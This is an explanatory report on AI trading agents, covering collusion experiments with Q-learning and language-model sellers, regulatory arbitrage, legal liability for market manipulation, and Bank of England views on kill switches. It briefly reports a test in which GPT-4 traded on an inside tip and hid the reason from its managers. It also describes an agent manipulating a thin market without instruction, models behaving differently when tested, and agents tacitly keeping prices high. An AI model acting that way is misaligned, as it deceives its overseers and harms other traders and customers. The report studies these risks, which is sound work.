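High prices could simply mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. Programs that had no memory, or that ignored future profits, priced close to the competitive level, as the theory predicts.

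The programs learned very slowly. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about 590 days at one period a minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains part of the delay. While a rival is still choosing prices at random, it doesn't punish anyone, so a program can't yet learn that cheating leads to punishment.

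The same paper cites a field study by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose gradually, over about two years, after the stations adopted pricing software. According to Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted it. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that newer learning methods need much less practice than Q-learning to reach high prices, so the slow pace of the early experiments offers limited reassurance.

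### Two ways trading programs hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) moved the experiment to a financial market. In each period, several Q-learning traders learn the true value of a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Other traders buy and sell at random. A third group ignores news and buys more when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of the informed and random orders.

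An arbitrageur who can see the price on another exchange is in much the same position as the informed traders. The harder they all trade, the closer the price gets to the true value and the less each of them earns. They can collude by trading less on what they know, so that the price doesn't fully reach the true value. The programs learned to do this in two ways.

In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignore news, the programs came to rely on the threat of aggressive trading to keep one another in check. Each could see the previous period's price. If it had moved only part of the way to the true value, the programs had probably all held back, and they held back again. If it had moved a long way, they all traded aggressively for a while. This works only if the price shows fairly reliably what the others did. Dou and colleagues prove that such threats cannot work when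 there is too much random trading or too few investors ignore the news.

The programs still held back in noisier markets, but because of a learning error. Suppose a large order earns $2 on average, but luck turns that into a gain of $12 or a loss of $8, equally often. A small order always earns $1. A program that loses $8 on its first large order gives large orders a low score and stops placing them, so the score is never corrected. A program that gains $12 keeps placing large orders until their score falls to about the right level. The errors that last are therefore the ones that make programs too cautious, and when every program makes them, they all earn more than they would by competing.

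Dou and colleagues call collusion through threats "artificial intelligence" and collusion through learning errors "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid, left prices further from true value, and grew stronger when there were fewer informed traders. More random trading weakened collusion through threats but strengthened collusion through learning errors.

The learning error could also affect arbitrage. In the sixty-cent example from the first section, a successful trade earns 25 cents and a failed one can lose 35. An agent that judges trade sizes by its own results might give up on large trades after a few early failures.

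Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which the Wharton paper uses in some form 322 times while denying any agreement or intent. The objection matters for the law, which mostly targets agreements, but it matters less to customers, who pay for a wider gap either way. The word does cover two different arrangements here, though. In one, a trader who cheats gets punished. In the other, a trader who notices the arrangement can place larger orders and keep the profit.

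### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained when they enter a market, so they might collude without the long practice that Q-learning needs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this with pricing agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. The agents kept prices above the competitive level under differently worded instructions, although the wording affected how high the prices went.

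Keppo and colleagues then tested whether this holds when the agents differ. Their sellers ran on an open model from the DeepSeek family. Every round, each agent received up to 100 past rounds of its own prices, sales and profits, along with its rivals' prices, and wrote a plan for later rounds. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each set-up ten times.

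| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alike | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 |
| Three alike | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 |
| Four alike | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 |
| Five alike | Never | $1.51 | $1.31 |
| Two, one of which ignores the future | 141 | $1.62 | $1.47 |
| Two, one of which can't see its rival's prices | 151 | $1.58 | $1.47 |
| Two, one of which is a smaller model | 458 | $1.78 | $1.47 |
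| A language model and a Q-learning program | Never | $1.51 to $1.58 | $1.47 |

At one round a minute, two agents would settle in a little over three hours. Collusion weakened when the agents had different aims or information and mostly failed when one of them was a different kind of program. Differences in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model ended up following the larger one.

The table's competitive prices for three or more sellers come from putting the study's settings into its demand formula. The paper compares every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, so it puts the five-seller price only 3% above the competitive level. The five-seller price is about 15% above $1.31, the competitive price for five sellers. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but they didn't compete the price all the way down either.

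Settling alone isn't evidence of collusion, since two sellers that both ignored the future settled at the competitive price after 159 rounds. The test for settling is also harder to pass with five sellers, because an experiment by any one of them restarts the count.

A smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced higher prices. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, and agents that differed in patience or information charged 36% to 42% more. When the researchers told two patient agents to avoid collusion, the price fell to $1.04, barely above the cost of $1.00. But an owner has little reason to give that instruction, and a regulator might not be able to check whether the owner had.

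### Does anyone punish a cheater?

Keppo and colleagues measured prices and quoted what the agents wrote, which often included a wish to avoid price wars. Neither the prices nor the quotes show what an agent would do if its rival cheated. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cheat for one period, and comparing its rival's next move in the two versions. For example, if both agents charge $1.81 and one is forced to charge $1.63, a rival that matches the cut will next charge $1.63 in the copy but still $1.81 in the original.

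The test flagged the agents expected to fail it. Q-learning sellers answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and language models told to punish price cuts did so. Without that instruction, language models rarely did. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 clearly matched its rival's cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. The other models wrote about them less often and never retaliated.

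The trading results are more relevant to arbitrage. Tran and Yu used a market like the one in Dou and colleagues' study, with two or more traders who know an asset's value. No language-model trader punished a rival unless told to, and those prompted without further training earned no more than they would have under competition. When one model could send its rival a message each period, most of its messages proposed acting together, but it never made a threat or responded when the rival cheated. In one market, a small model trained against copies of itself earned about 15% more than it would have under competition, roughly what a cartel would earn. But it had only learned to set its order equal to the asset's value, and it ignored a rival that cheated.

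In Tran and Yu's study, Q-learning traders held back, going 86% of the way from competition to a perfect cartel. Yet when one of them cheated, no rival reacted and the cheating was profitable, which confirms the learning error that Dou and colleagues describe. Even with little random trading, rivals reacted only weakly and cheating was still profitable, so no effective threat of retaliation appeared. But in Dou and colleagues' theory, such threats can't work without investors who ignore news, and Tran and Yu's market has none, so the two studies may not conflict.

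Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices, by reinforcement learning against different rivals. The results depended on the rival:

- Against copies of itself, a model learned a fixed markup and ignored what its rival did.
- Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish.
- Against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts.

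Two copies of the second model charged the same high prices as two copies of the third. Only the third model could enforce those prices, and only in four of nine training runs. A regulator who looked only at prices couldn't tell the two pairs apart, but a single competitor could break up the second model's pair by undercutting it.

These were simulated markets with two sellers or a few traders, and the trained models were very small. Tran and Yu warn that their results don't show that deployed trading systems are safe. Stronger models with longer memories might learn to punish.

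### Missing the competitive price by accident

An agent can also leave a gap open because it trades badly. Tran and Yu found that models without reasoning barely changed the size of their orders when the market became deeper. In the two-venue example, suppose two agents always trade 250 units each. They leave 2 cents of the 4-cent gap open, as a cartel would. If the market becomes twice as deep, so that it takes 500 units to move the gap by a cent, they leave 3 cents, more than a cartel would. If it becomes half as deep, they close the gap completely. An observer could therefore mistake fixed order sizes for collusion in a deeper market and for fierce competition in a shallower one.

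*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in a much simpler market. The study repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25 and could trade one unit per round. If everyone who could gain from a trade made one, there would be six trades at about $2.00.

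Smith's human traders got close to that price within five rounds. Their prices typically differed from $2.00 by 11.8% in the first round and 3.5% in the last. For GPT-5.4 mini, the best of the three models, the figure fell from 27.6% to 11.7%, and its average price in the last round was $2.13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average price was 9% to 13% above $2.00 from the second round on.

The full GPT-5.4 did worst, averaging between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round. Its agents kept improving their offers by one cent and rarely accepted anyone else's, so many rounds ended before buyers and sellers could agree on prices. In the worst round they achieved only 36% of the possible gains from trade. This can't be a successful cartel, because it cost traders on both sides money.

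Some researchers have treated high prices and one-cent undercutting as signs that language models collude. Struski and colleagues argue that both can appear when agents simply copy the offers they see. High prices are evidence of collusion only if the same agents would reach the competitive price when they aren't colluding, and these agents didn't. For the same reason, the five sellers that stayed 15% above the competitive price without ever settling may not have been colluding.

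Customers lose whether agents collude or simply choose the wrong order size, but the remedies differ. Hiding trades from rivals can break up a cartel that relies on punishment, because nobody can tell who cheated. It doesn't help when an agent chooses the wrong order size. Fixing that requires a better model or a competitor that trades properly.

### Which markets come closest

| Market | Serious rivals | Can rivals see the trades? | Entry |
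|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange to pool, on Ethereum | About three firms | The pool trade only | Hard |
| Between blockchains | A few large traders | Both trades | Moderate, but needs coins in several places |
| Conversions on Polymarket | About ten addresses | Yes | Easy |
| Probing for gaps on rollups | Many | Yes | Very easy |
| Between centralised exchanges | Unknown | Prices and sizes, but no names | Needs low fees |
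| Very small markets | Up to about ten | Varies | A few dollars a month |

Arbitrage between exchanges and Ethereum pools best fits the conditions for collusion. With three firms, each must give future profits a weight of at least 0.67 for collusion to hold, and a new block every 12 seconds gives them plenty of chances to retaliate. The firms bid against one another for places in each block, so collusion would probably show up as lower payments to block builders. The three leaders paid builders 71% of their revenue, which suggests competition, but only weakly, because some of that money stayed within the same business.

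Builders could also help enforce restraint. As Aldridge explains, they decide which transactions go into a block and in what order. A builder allied with a group of arbitrageurs could leave out the trades of anyone who took more than their share, although the cheater could send them to another builder.

Visible trades on a blockchain only partly help colluders detect cheating, because they show addresses rather than owners. An agent can limit its trades from its usual address, as agreed, and take the rest of the price gap from a new one. Its rivals would see a newcomer and might not know whom to punish. On centralised exchanges, rivals would see only that the gap had closed, which ordinary customers' trades could also have caused.

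In very small markets, the obstacle to collusion is cheap entry. If all the agents in the two-venue example colluded perfectly, newcomers would keep joining until 30 agents were sharing the $200 a month. Each would get about $6.67, barely more than the $6.50 it costs to run one. The gap would stay at 2 cents, but nearly all the profit would go on model fees. With 30 agents, the required weight is also 0.97.

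A single ordinary bot could also end the collusion, because it trades on every profitable price gap regardless of how its rivals might respond. Such bots already operate wherever prices come in a standard format. Language-model agents that check prices every few minutes couldn't stop a bot that reacts in milliseconds, and threatening to compete with it would have little effect.

That leaves markets where ordinary bots can't easily follow, such as obscure event contracts that only an agent reading the rules would recognize as related. A few agents built on the same model might find the same pairs and choose similar trade sizes, just as they share other errors. If none of them tried a larger trade, the price gaps could stay open without anyone enforcing restraint, though the first agent to try one would keep the extra profit.

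Records of past trades between blockchains could help tell these cases apart, because both halves of each trade are public. When one arbitrageur starts taking more of a recurring price gap, a competitor that cares only about today's profit should trade less, because less of the gap is left. A competitor that instead trades more than the remaining gap justifies is giving up money now, which would be a sign that it is punishing the first arbitrageur.

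## Do agents move trading to where rules are weakest?

Owners mostly decide where their agents trade, and there is little sign so far that agents seek out weak rules by themselves. But agents could still help move trading to loosely regulated venues, because their arbitrage makes prices there more reliable.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the place or legal category with the lightest rules. As in ordinary arbitrage, the same exposure has two prices, but here part of the difference is the cost of obeying the rules.

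### Three ways around a rule

One way to move trading to where rules are weaker is to change a product's legal label. Someone who expects Germany to beat France can bet with a bookmaker or buy an event contract. Online bookmakers in New York pay the state 51% of what they win from customers, so a bookmaker that keeps $5 of every $100 staked pays $2.55 in tax and has $2.45 left. An exchange that lists the same outcome as an event contract under federal derivatives law doesn't pay that tax, so it could charge customers about half as much and earn the same before other costs.

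Traders can also get exposure to a share through products that follow different rules. A share listed in New York is subject to price bands, trading halts and disclosure rules. A perpetual future that tracks the share, or a token that represents it, can trade on a crypto venue at weekends without those price bands, often with more borrowed money. The holder gets the gains and losses but usually no vote, and also loses money if the token's issuer or the exchange fails.

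The same trade can also move to another country. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority limited how much retail customers could borrow to bet on price changes. For cryptocurrencies, a $1,000 deposit could support a position of only $2,000. An offshore exchange that allows positions of 50 times the deposit would let the same customer hold $50,000. The authority later warned that some brokers were inviting customers to move their accounts to sister companies outside the EU.

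The remaining way to avoid regulation is to leave no one for regulators to hold responsible. The founders of a crypto trading platform called bZeroX handed control to holders of its token, a group later known as the Ooki DAO. The CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, described this as an attempt to put the platform beyond enforcement. It sued the group in 2022 and delivered the papers partly through the help chat on the group's website. The group did not appear in court, and the CFTC won a penalty of $643,542 by default in 2023. The case established that such a group can be liable, but collecting money from anonymous token holders may be difficult.

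### Do agents choose the venue?

An agent can trade only where it has money and permission. Robinhood confines its customers' agents to separate accounts at a regulated broker. The 3,505 agents that traded joke cryptocurrencies all used one company's platform, and the organisers of Alpha Arena picked the exchange its agents used. In each case a person or a company chose the venue. Robinhood's many agent accounts trade under fairly strict rules, so agents don't necessarily move trading to weakly regulated markets.

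An owner can let the agent choose the venue, though, by funding accounts on several and telling it to trade wherever it is cheapest. Suppose a regulated exchange charges 0.30% per trade and an offshore one charges 0.10%, but the offshore exchange has a 5% chance each year of failing and losing its customers' money. Keeping $10,000 there then costs an average of $500 a year, and the lower fee saves more than that only if the agent trades more than $250,000 a year. Few people with $10,000 trade that much, but an agent that turns over the whole account once a day reaches that figure in 25 days. Frequent trading therefore favours the cheaper venue even when the agent accounts for the risk of failure correctly, and an agent that compares only fees would choose it every time.

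Identity checks also steer agents towards blockchains. A broker must identify its customers, but software can create a blockchain wallet in seconds without giving a name. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These restrictions protect customers from agents that make mistakes or fall for fraud, but customers who still want to use an agent may move to a venue that accepts any wallet.

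Arbitrage can help a weakly regulated venue even if no agent prefers to trade there. Suppose a token that tracks an American share trades offshore at 2% away from the New York price. Few people would accept that gap to save 0.2% in fees. If arbitrage agents narrow it to 0.1%, the token becomes the cheaper way to buy. The offshore venue gets accurate prices without running the market that produces them. Arbitrage works less well at weekends, when New York is closed and arbitrageurs can't easily offset what they buy.

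These are reasons to expect an effect, but nobody seems to have measured its size. One test would be to give agents equal funds on a regulated and an unregulated venue and record where they trade under different instructions. Another would be to compare how quickly agent-run accounts and other accounts leave after a country tightens its rules.

### What each venue must do

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets features of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement, which covers language-model agents as well as simple bots. An investment firm that trades this way must test its algorithms, cap the price, size and number of orders before they go out, watch its trading in real time, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each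 substantial update.

These rules are hard to apply to agents. Some agents rewrite their own strategy code, so a firm would need to decide which rewrites count as substantial and hold those back for approval. Testing relies on software behaving the same way afterwards, but Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. A model provider can also change a model after the firm has tested it.

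Under the American market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker that gives customers access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors, and must control those checks itself. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software in August 2012 and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC fined it $12 million. Regulators didn't have to show that Knight meant to disrupt the market, only that its controls were inadequate.

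| Where an agent trades | Checks before an order | Ways to stop trading | Who must run the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU stock exchange, through an investment firm | Testing, and caps on price, size and number of orders | The firm cancels its orders; the exchange halts trading | The firm and the exchange |
| American stock exchange, through a broker | Credit limits and checks for errors | The broker blocks the account; halts apply on all exchanges | The broker and the exchanges |
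| Prediction market with a CFTC licence | Controls that the exchange designs to prevent disruption | The exchange halts its own market | Mainly the exchange |
| Crypto exchange with an EU licence | Rejection of orders beyond preset prices and sizes | The exchange halts its own market | The exchange |
| Blockchain pool | Whatever the pool's code checks | Often none | Often nobody |

A private customer who uses an agent is usually not an investment firm and so has no duty to test the agent. On a stock exchange, the broker's checks still apply to the agent's orders. On venues lower in the table, there are fewer intermediaries between the agent and the market, and in many pools the only limits are those the agent's owner sets.

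### Event contracts: derivatives or bets?

The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC exclusive authority over derivatives on the exchanges it licenses. Those exchanges can list a new contract by certifying that it follows the rules, and Kalshi began listing sports contracts this way in January 2025. Several states told it to stop, arguing that the contracts were sports bets that needed a state gambling licence. Kalshi replied that federal law overrides state law for these contracts. The Act complicates both positions because it also lets the CFTC forbid contracts that involve gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest.

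Courts have disagreed about Kalshi. Federal judges sided with it in New Jersey in April 2025 and against it in Maryland that August. A Nevada judge first protected Kalshi, then ruled against it in November. A Massachusetts state judge ruled against its sports contracts in January 2026, but a federal appeals court upheld the New Jersey decision in April. The CFTC has sided with the exchanges. In February 2026 it told another appeals court that it had exclusive authority, and in March it asked for public comments as a first step towards new rules for prediction markets.

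The CFTC does regulate event contracts. A licensed exchange must watch for manipulation, keep records and avoid listing contracts that are easy to manipulate. The missing rules are mainly gambling laws, such as those that impose state taxes, set a higher minimum age (21 in most states that allow sports betting, against 18 on most prediction markets), and let problem gamblers ban themselves through state lists.

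The outcome also matters to an arbitrageur who has bet on one team with a bookmaker and bought an event contract on the other. If a court ordered the exchange to close its sports markets early and refund customers, the arbitrageur would be left with an unhedged bet with the bookmaker. A state-by-state system would also create price gaps that only people in certain states could close.

### Gaps in crypto law

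For a long time, no federal agency fully regulated the ordinary buying and selling of coins such as bitcoin in the United States. The CFTC could prosecute fraud and manipulation, but could not license the exchanges or set their trading controls. The House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025 to close much of this gap. The bill stalled in the Senate Banking Committee in January 2026 after Coinbase withdrew its support.

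The EU went further with its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since 30 December 2024. Countries could let existing firms operate without a licence until July 2026 at the latest. MiCA bans manipulation of coins that trade on EU platforms, wherever the manipulator is, and requires exchanges to look for it. It doesn't impose the duties of an algorithmic trading firm on a trader who runs a bot, and it excludes fully decentralised services with no intermediary. Tokens that legally count as shares or other financial instruments fall under the older securities rules instead.

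In June 2026, after Robinhood allowed outside agents, House Democrats wrote to the SEC about AI trading agents. They were concerned about the safety of agentic trading and its effect on investor protection, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Those concerns involve customers of a regulated broker, but people who connect an agent to an offshore exchange may have no American broker for the SEC to question.

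### When an agent manipulates a market without being told to

Suppose an owner gives an agent some futures and tells it to earn as much as possible. The agent carries out the manipulation from the earlier thin-market example, pushing up the price in the small pool where the futures settle and earning almost $30,000 at other traders' expense. The owner never mentioned manipulation, and the agent's instructions didn't forbid it.

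Agents could move trading to where rules are weakest. In a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta, a learning program that took account of its own effect on prices learned that manipulation was its best strategy, though nobody had programmed it to manipulate. In a 2023 test by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure to perform. When it received an inside tip, it usually traded on it despite knowing that its managers disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the reason from them.

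Under American law, whether trading is legal often depends on the trader's intent. To prove price manipulation under the Commodity Exchange Act, the CFTC generally has to show that the trader specifically intended to create an artificial price. The ban on spoofing covers only orders placed "with the intent to cancel" them. A bot that cancels 95% of its orders because prices keep changing can look the same in the trade data as one that places orders just to cancel them.

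With older software, prosecutors could look at what the owner had asked for. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the 2010 law against spoofing, had hired a programmer to build his trading software, and the programmer testified about Coscia's instructions. If an agent finds the strategy on its own, there is no such witness. The agent's written reasoning may help, but an Alpha Arena test showed that it isn't always reliable.

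Fines deter manipulation less if intent is harder to prove when an agent designed the strategy. If the fine is $100,000, manipulation that earns $30,000 is unprofitable only when the chance of conviction is above 30%. Suppose prosecutors could prove intent half the time when a person had designed the strategy, but only a tenth of the time when an agent had. The expected fine would fall from $50,000 to $10,000, and owners who carelessly let their agents manipulate the market would profit on average. They would also have a reason to keep few records and ask few questions.

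In the US, the CFTC can act against fraud-based manipulation even if it was reckless rather than intentional, so an owner who ignored clear warnings about an agent could be liable. Firms registered with the CFTC must also supervise their trading diligently, and failing to do so is an offence in itself. But that duty doesn't cover an unregistered person who runs an agent from a crypto wallet.

EU regulators can fine a trader whose orders push a price to an artificial level without having to prove intent. The trader can argue that the orders had a legitimate reason, a defense that should protect ordinary arbitrage because arbitrage brings a price closer to prices elsewhere. EU criminal cases generally still require intent. The effect-based rule suits AI agents better, but it might also penalize traders whose agents accidentally move a thin market.

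The owner is the person most likely to be held responsible for the agent, because the owner chose its goal and kept the profit. Robinhood's terms make customers bear their agents' losses, but they can't determine who is responsible to other traders whom an agent has harmed.

Developers are harder to hold liable. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Navinder Sarao, the London trader accused of spoofing. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. In 2023 another judge dismissed a lawsuit that blamed Uniswap's developers for fraudulent tokens in its pools. She compared it to holding the maker of a self-driving car responsible because someone used the car to rob a bank. That comparison fits less well when a trading agent chooses the illegal trade itself.

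The model provider sells a general service and may not know that a customer is using it to trade. The EU's new product liability law, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, property damage and lost data, not purely financial losses. A provider's legal position would look weaker if it advertised its model for trading and knew that the model tended to manipulate thin markets.

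A venue is responsible for its own controls if it has a licence. It can see all the orders in its own market, and so can spot patterns that the owner of one agent can't, but it can't see positions elsewhere. In the example, the pool would show only a large purchase, and the futures exchange would show only a profitable position.

Breeden said in June that people can't realistically approve every action an agent takes, and that more sophisticated rules on accountability may be needed. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* reported that at the same event she compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched, and that she wanted a human to be responsible for each model. Business Quarter reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the whole financial system, has since called liability and compensation unresolved.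 The FPC also wants firms to establish which system started a transaction, whom it acted for, and what authority it had.

### A price gap or a software flaw

An agent told to seek profit may find software flaws as well as price gaps. An arbitrageur who trades on a price gap between two exchanges accepts offers that other people chose to make, while someone who exploits a flaw takes money that nobody offered, such as a balance credited by mistake. One way to tell them apart is that the price-gap trade would still work if the venue's software did what its operator had told customers it would do, whereas the mistaken credit would disappear.

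Cases in the middle are harder to judge. A constant-product pool with a stale price follows its published formula, and its depositors could have known that arbitrageurs would trade against it. Mango Markets' code also ran as written, but it used a price that the manipulator had inflated. A judge overturned the convictions, but someone who copied the scheme could still face other charges, civil claims or action under other countries' laws.

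An agent has no reliable way to settle such questions, and its owner may learn about the trade only afterwards. The simplest protection is a fixed list of venues and permitted actions, enforced by ordinary software, so that the agent can place orders but can't call arbitrary functions in someone else's code. The agent should also stop and ask its owner when a trade looks unusually profitable. It would miss some real opportunities this way, but a large price gap in an obscure market is often a mistake or a trap.

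### What the Bank of England has said

The Bank of England has said more publicly about trading agents than most regulators have. Its statements have become more specific over time, but none is yet a rule for AI trading agents.

In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the FPC, discussed two ways that firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability (Hall, 2024). The trading magazine Global Trading, in an article of the same title, reported that he was worried about agents that collude without detection or amplify a shock, and that he warned heads of trading that they would be responsible. He also wanted firms to have stop limits and a kill switch. Wang and Saxena's simulation showed that such limits should stop an agent from trading without making it sell.

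In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a complaint from Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden wrote that the Bank was already running simulations, including tests for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In her June speech, Breeden said the Bank is studying which features of an agent's design lead to herding, together with the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation owned by central banks) and Germany's Bundesbank. One project, Logos, puts language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers. The researchers can also test whether agents' goals could include public aims, and whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Breeden posed this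 as a question to study and didn't announce a plan.

A public aim would probably be hard to keep in an agent's goal. Suppose an agent gives up 0.1% a year by refusing to sell into a sharp fall. Its owner bears the whole cost of a benefit shared by everyone in the market. Owners would have a reason to remove the instruction, and on an anonymous venue nobody could make them keep it.

*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in late September that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wanted a kill switch before regulation arrives. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee was then warning that AI was increasing several risks to the financial system at once, so he may have been thinking of more than trading.

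Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches* as *Principals and Agents*. In economics, a principal relies on an agent to act in their interest. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity. Simulations better support the warning about volatility than the one about collusion, and ordinary software already withdrew liquidity in the crash of October 2025.

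Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them. It linked these developments mainly to cyber attacks and operational failures. The FPC also considered that many agents responding to the same information could move deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators would have less time to react, even if every agent did what its owner wanted. It judged that the use of agents in critical financial functions is still limited, and asked for safeguards to grow as agents gain authority.

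### The case for waiting

In October 2025, Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He described the job as monitoring whether AI use was growing as expected and whether the Bank had missed a risk. If it found a problem, it would usually speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

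Adoption figures give this view some support. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. In response to another question, 46% reported agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% reported agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. A Cambridge survey cited by Reuters (Seers, 2026) found that 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, but that figure doesn't show how much freedom the agents had, and finance firms use agents for many things besides trading.

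Rules written early can also fail. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed requirements for algorithmic traders, including giving officials access to their source code. Trading firms objected strongly, and in 2020 the CFTC replaced the proposal with three short principles for exchanges. Detailed rules for today's agents might become outdated as quickly. A badly designed trading halt could also make things worse, so it seems better to test halts in simulation before a crisis.

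The argument against waiting is that adoption can outrun lawmaking. Robinhood's customers opened more than 150,000 agent accounts in four months, whereas MiCA took full effect more than four years after the European Commission proposed it in September 2020. Before writing detailed rules, authorities can require better records, agree on who has the power to halt what, and test that power. These steps would be useful even if agents turned out to be harmless, so they are easier to justify now than a ban or a licence for every agent.

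### How far a kill switch reaches

An agent's owner can disconnect it, but may be asleep when it needs to be stopped. A broker or exchange can block the account, and on regulated venues they must usually have the ability to do so. Neither can stop the owner's agent from trading elsewhere.

Model providers seem to offer the widest reach because they could cut off many agents at once, wherever they trade. But an agent that has written a fast bot doesn't need the model for each trade, so the bot would keep running. Owners can also run an open model on their own computers. Breeden noted that open models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, and that people can break through their safeguards. Arbitrage doesn't require the strongest model, so an eight-month delay would hardly matter. Cutting off a popular model would also stop helpful traders, some in the middle of a trade.

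When a public authority halts the venues it supervises, some of the selling moves to the others, as in the earlier four-venue example. A switch intended to halt the whole market could therefore push trading towards the venues with the weakest rules during a crash if it doesn't cover them.

Authorities have some influence over unregulated venues through the businesses that connect those venues to ordinary money. Issuers of the largest dollar-pegged tokens can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet, and regulated exchanges can refuse coins from it. These methods can make manipulation less profitable afterwards, but someone has to identify the wallet first. That usually takes hours or days, while the worst of the October 2025 crash took minutes.

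Some pools have an administrator who can pause them. Pausing a pool would be the closest thing to a circuit breaker on a blockchain, and it could happen within seconds if software triggered it. But MiCA exempts only fully decentralised services, and the CFTC looks for whoever controls a platform. An operator who keeps the power to pause a pool is easier to regulate, and so has a reason to give that power up.
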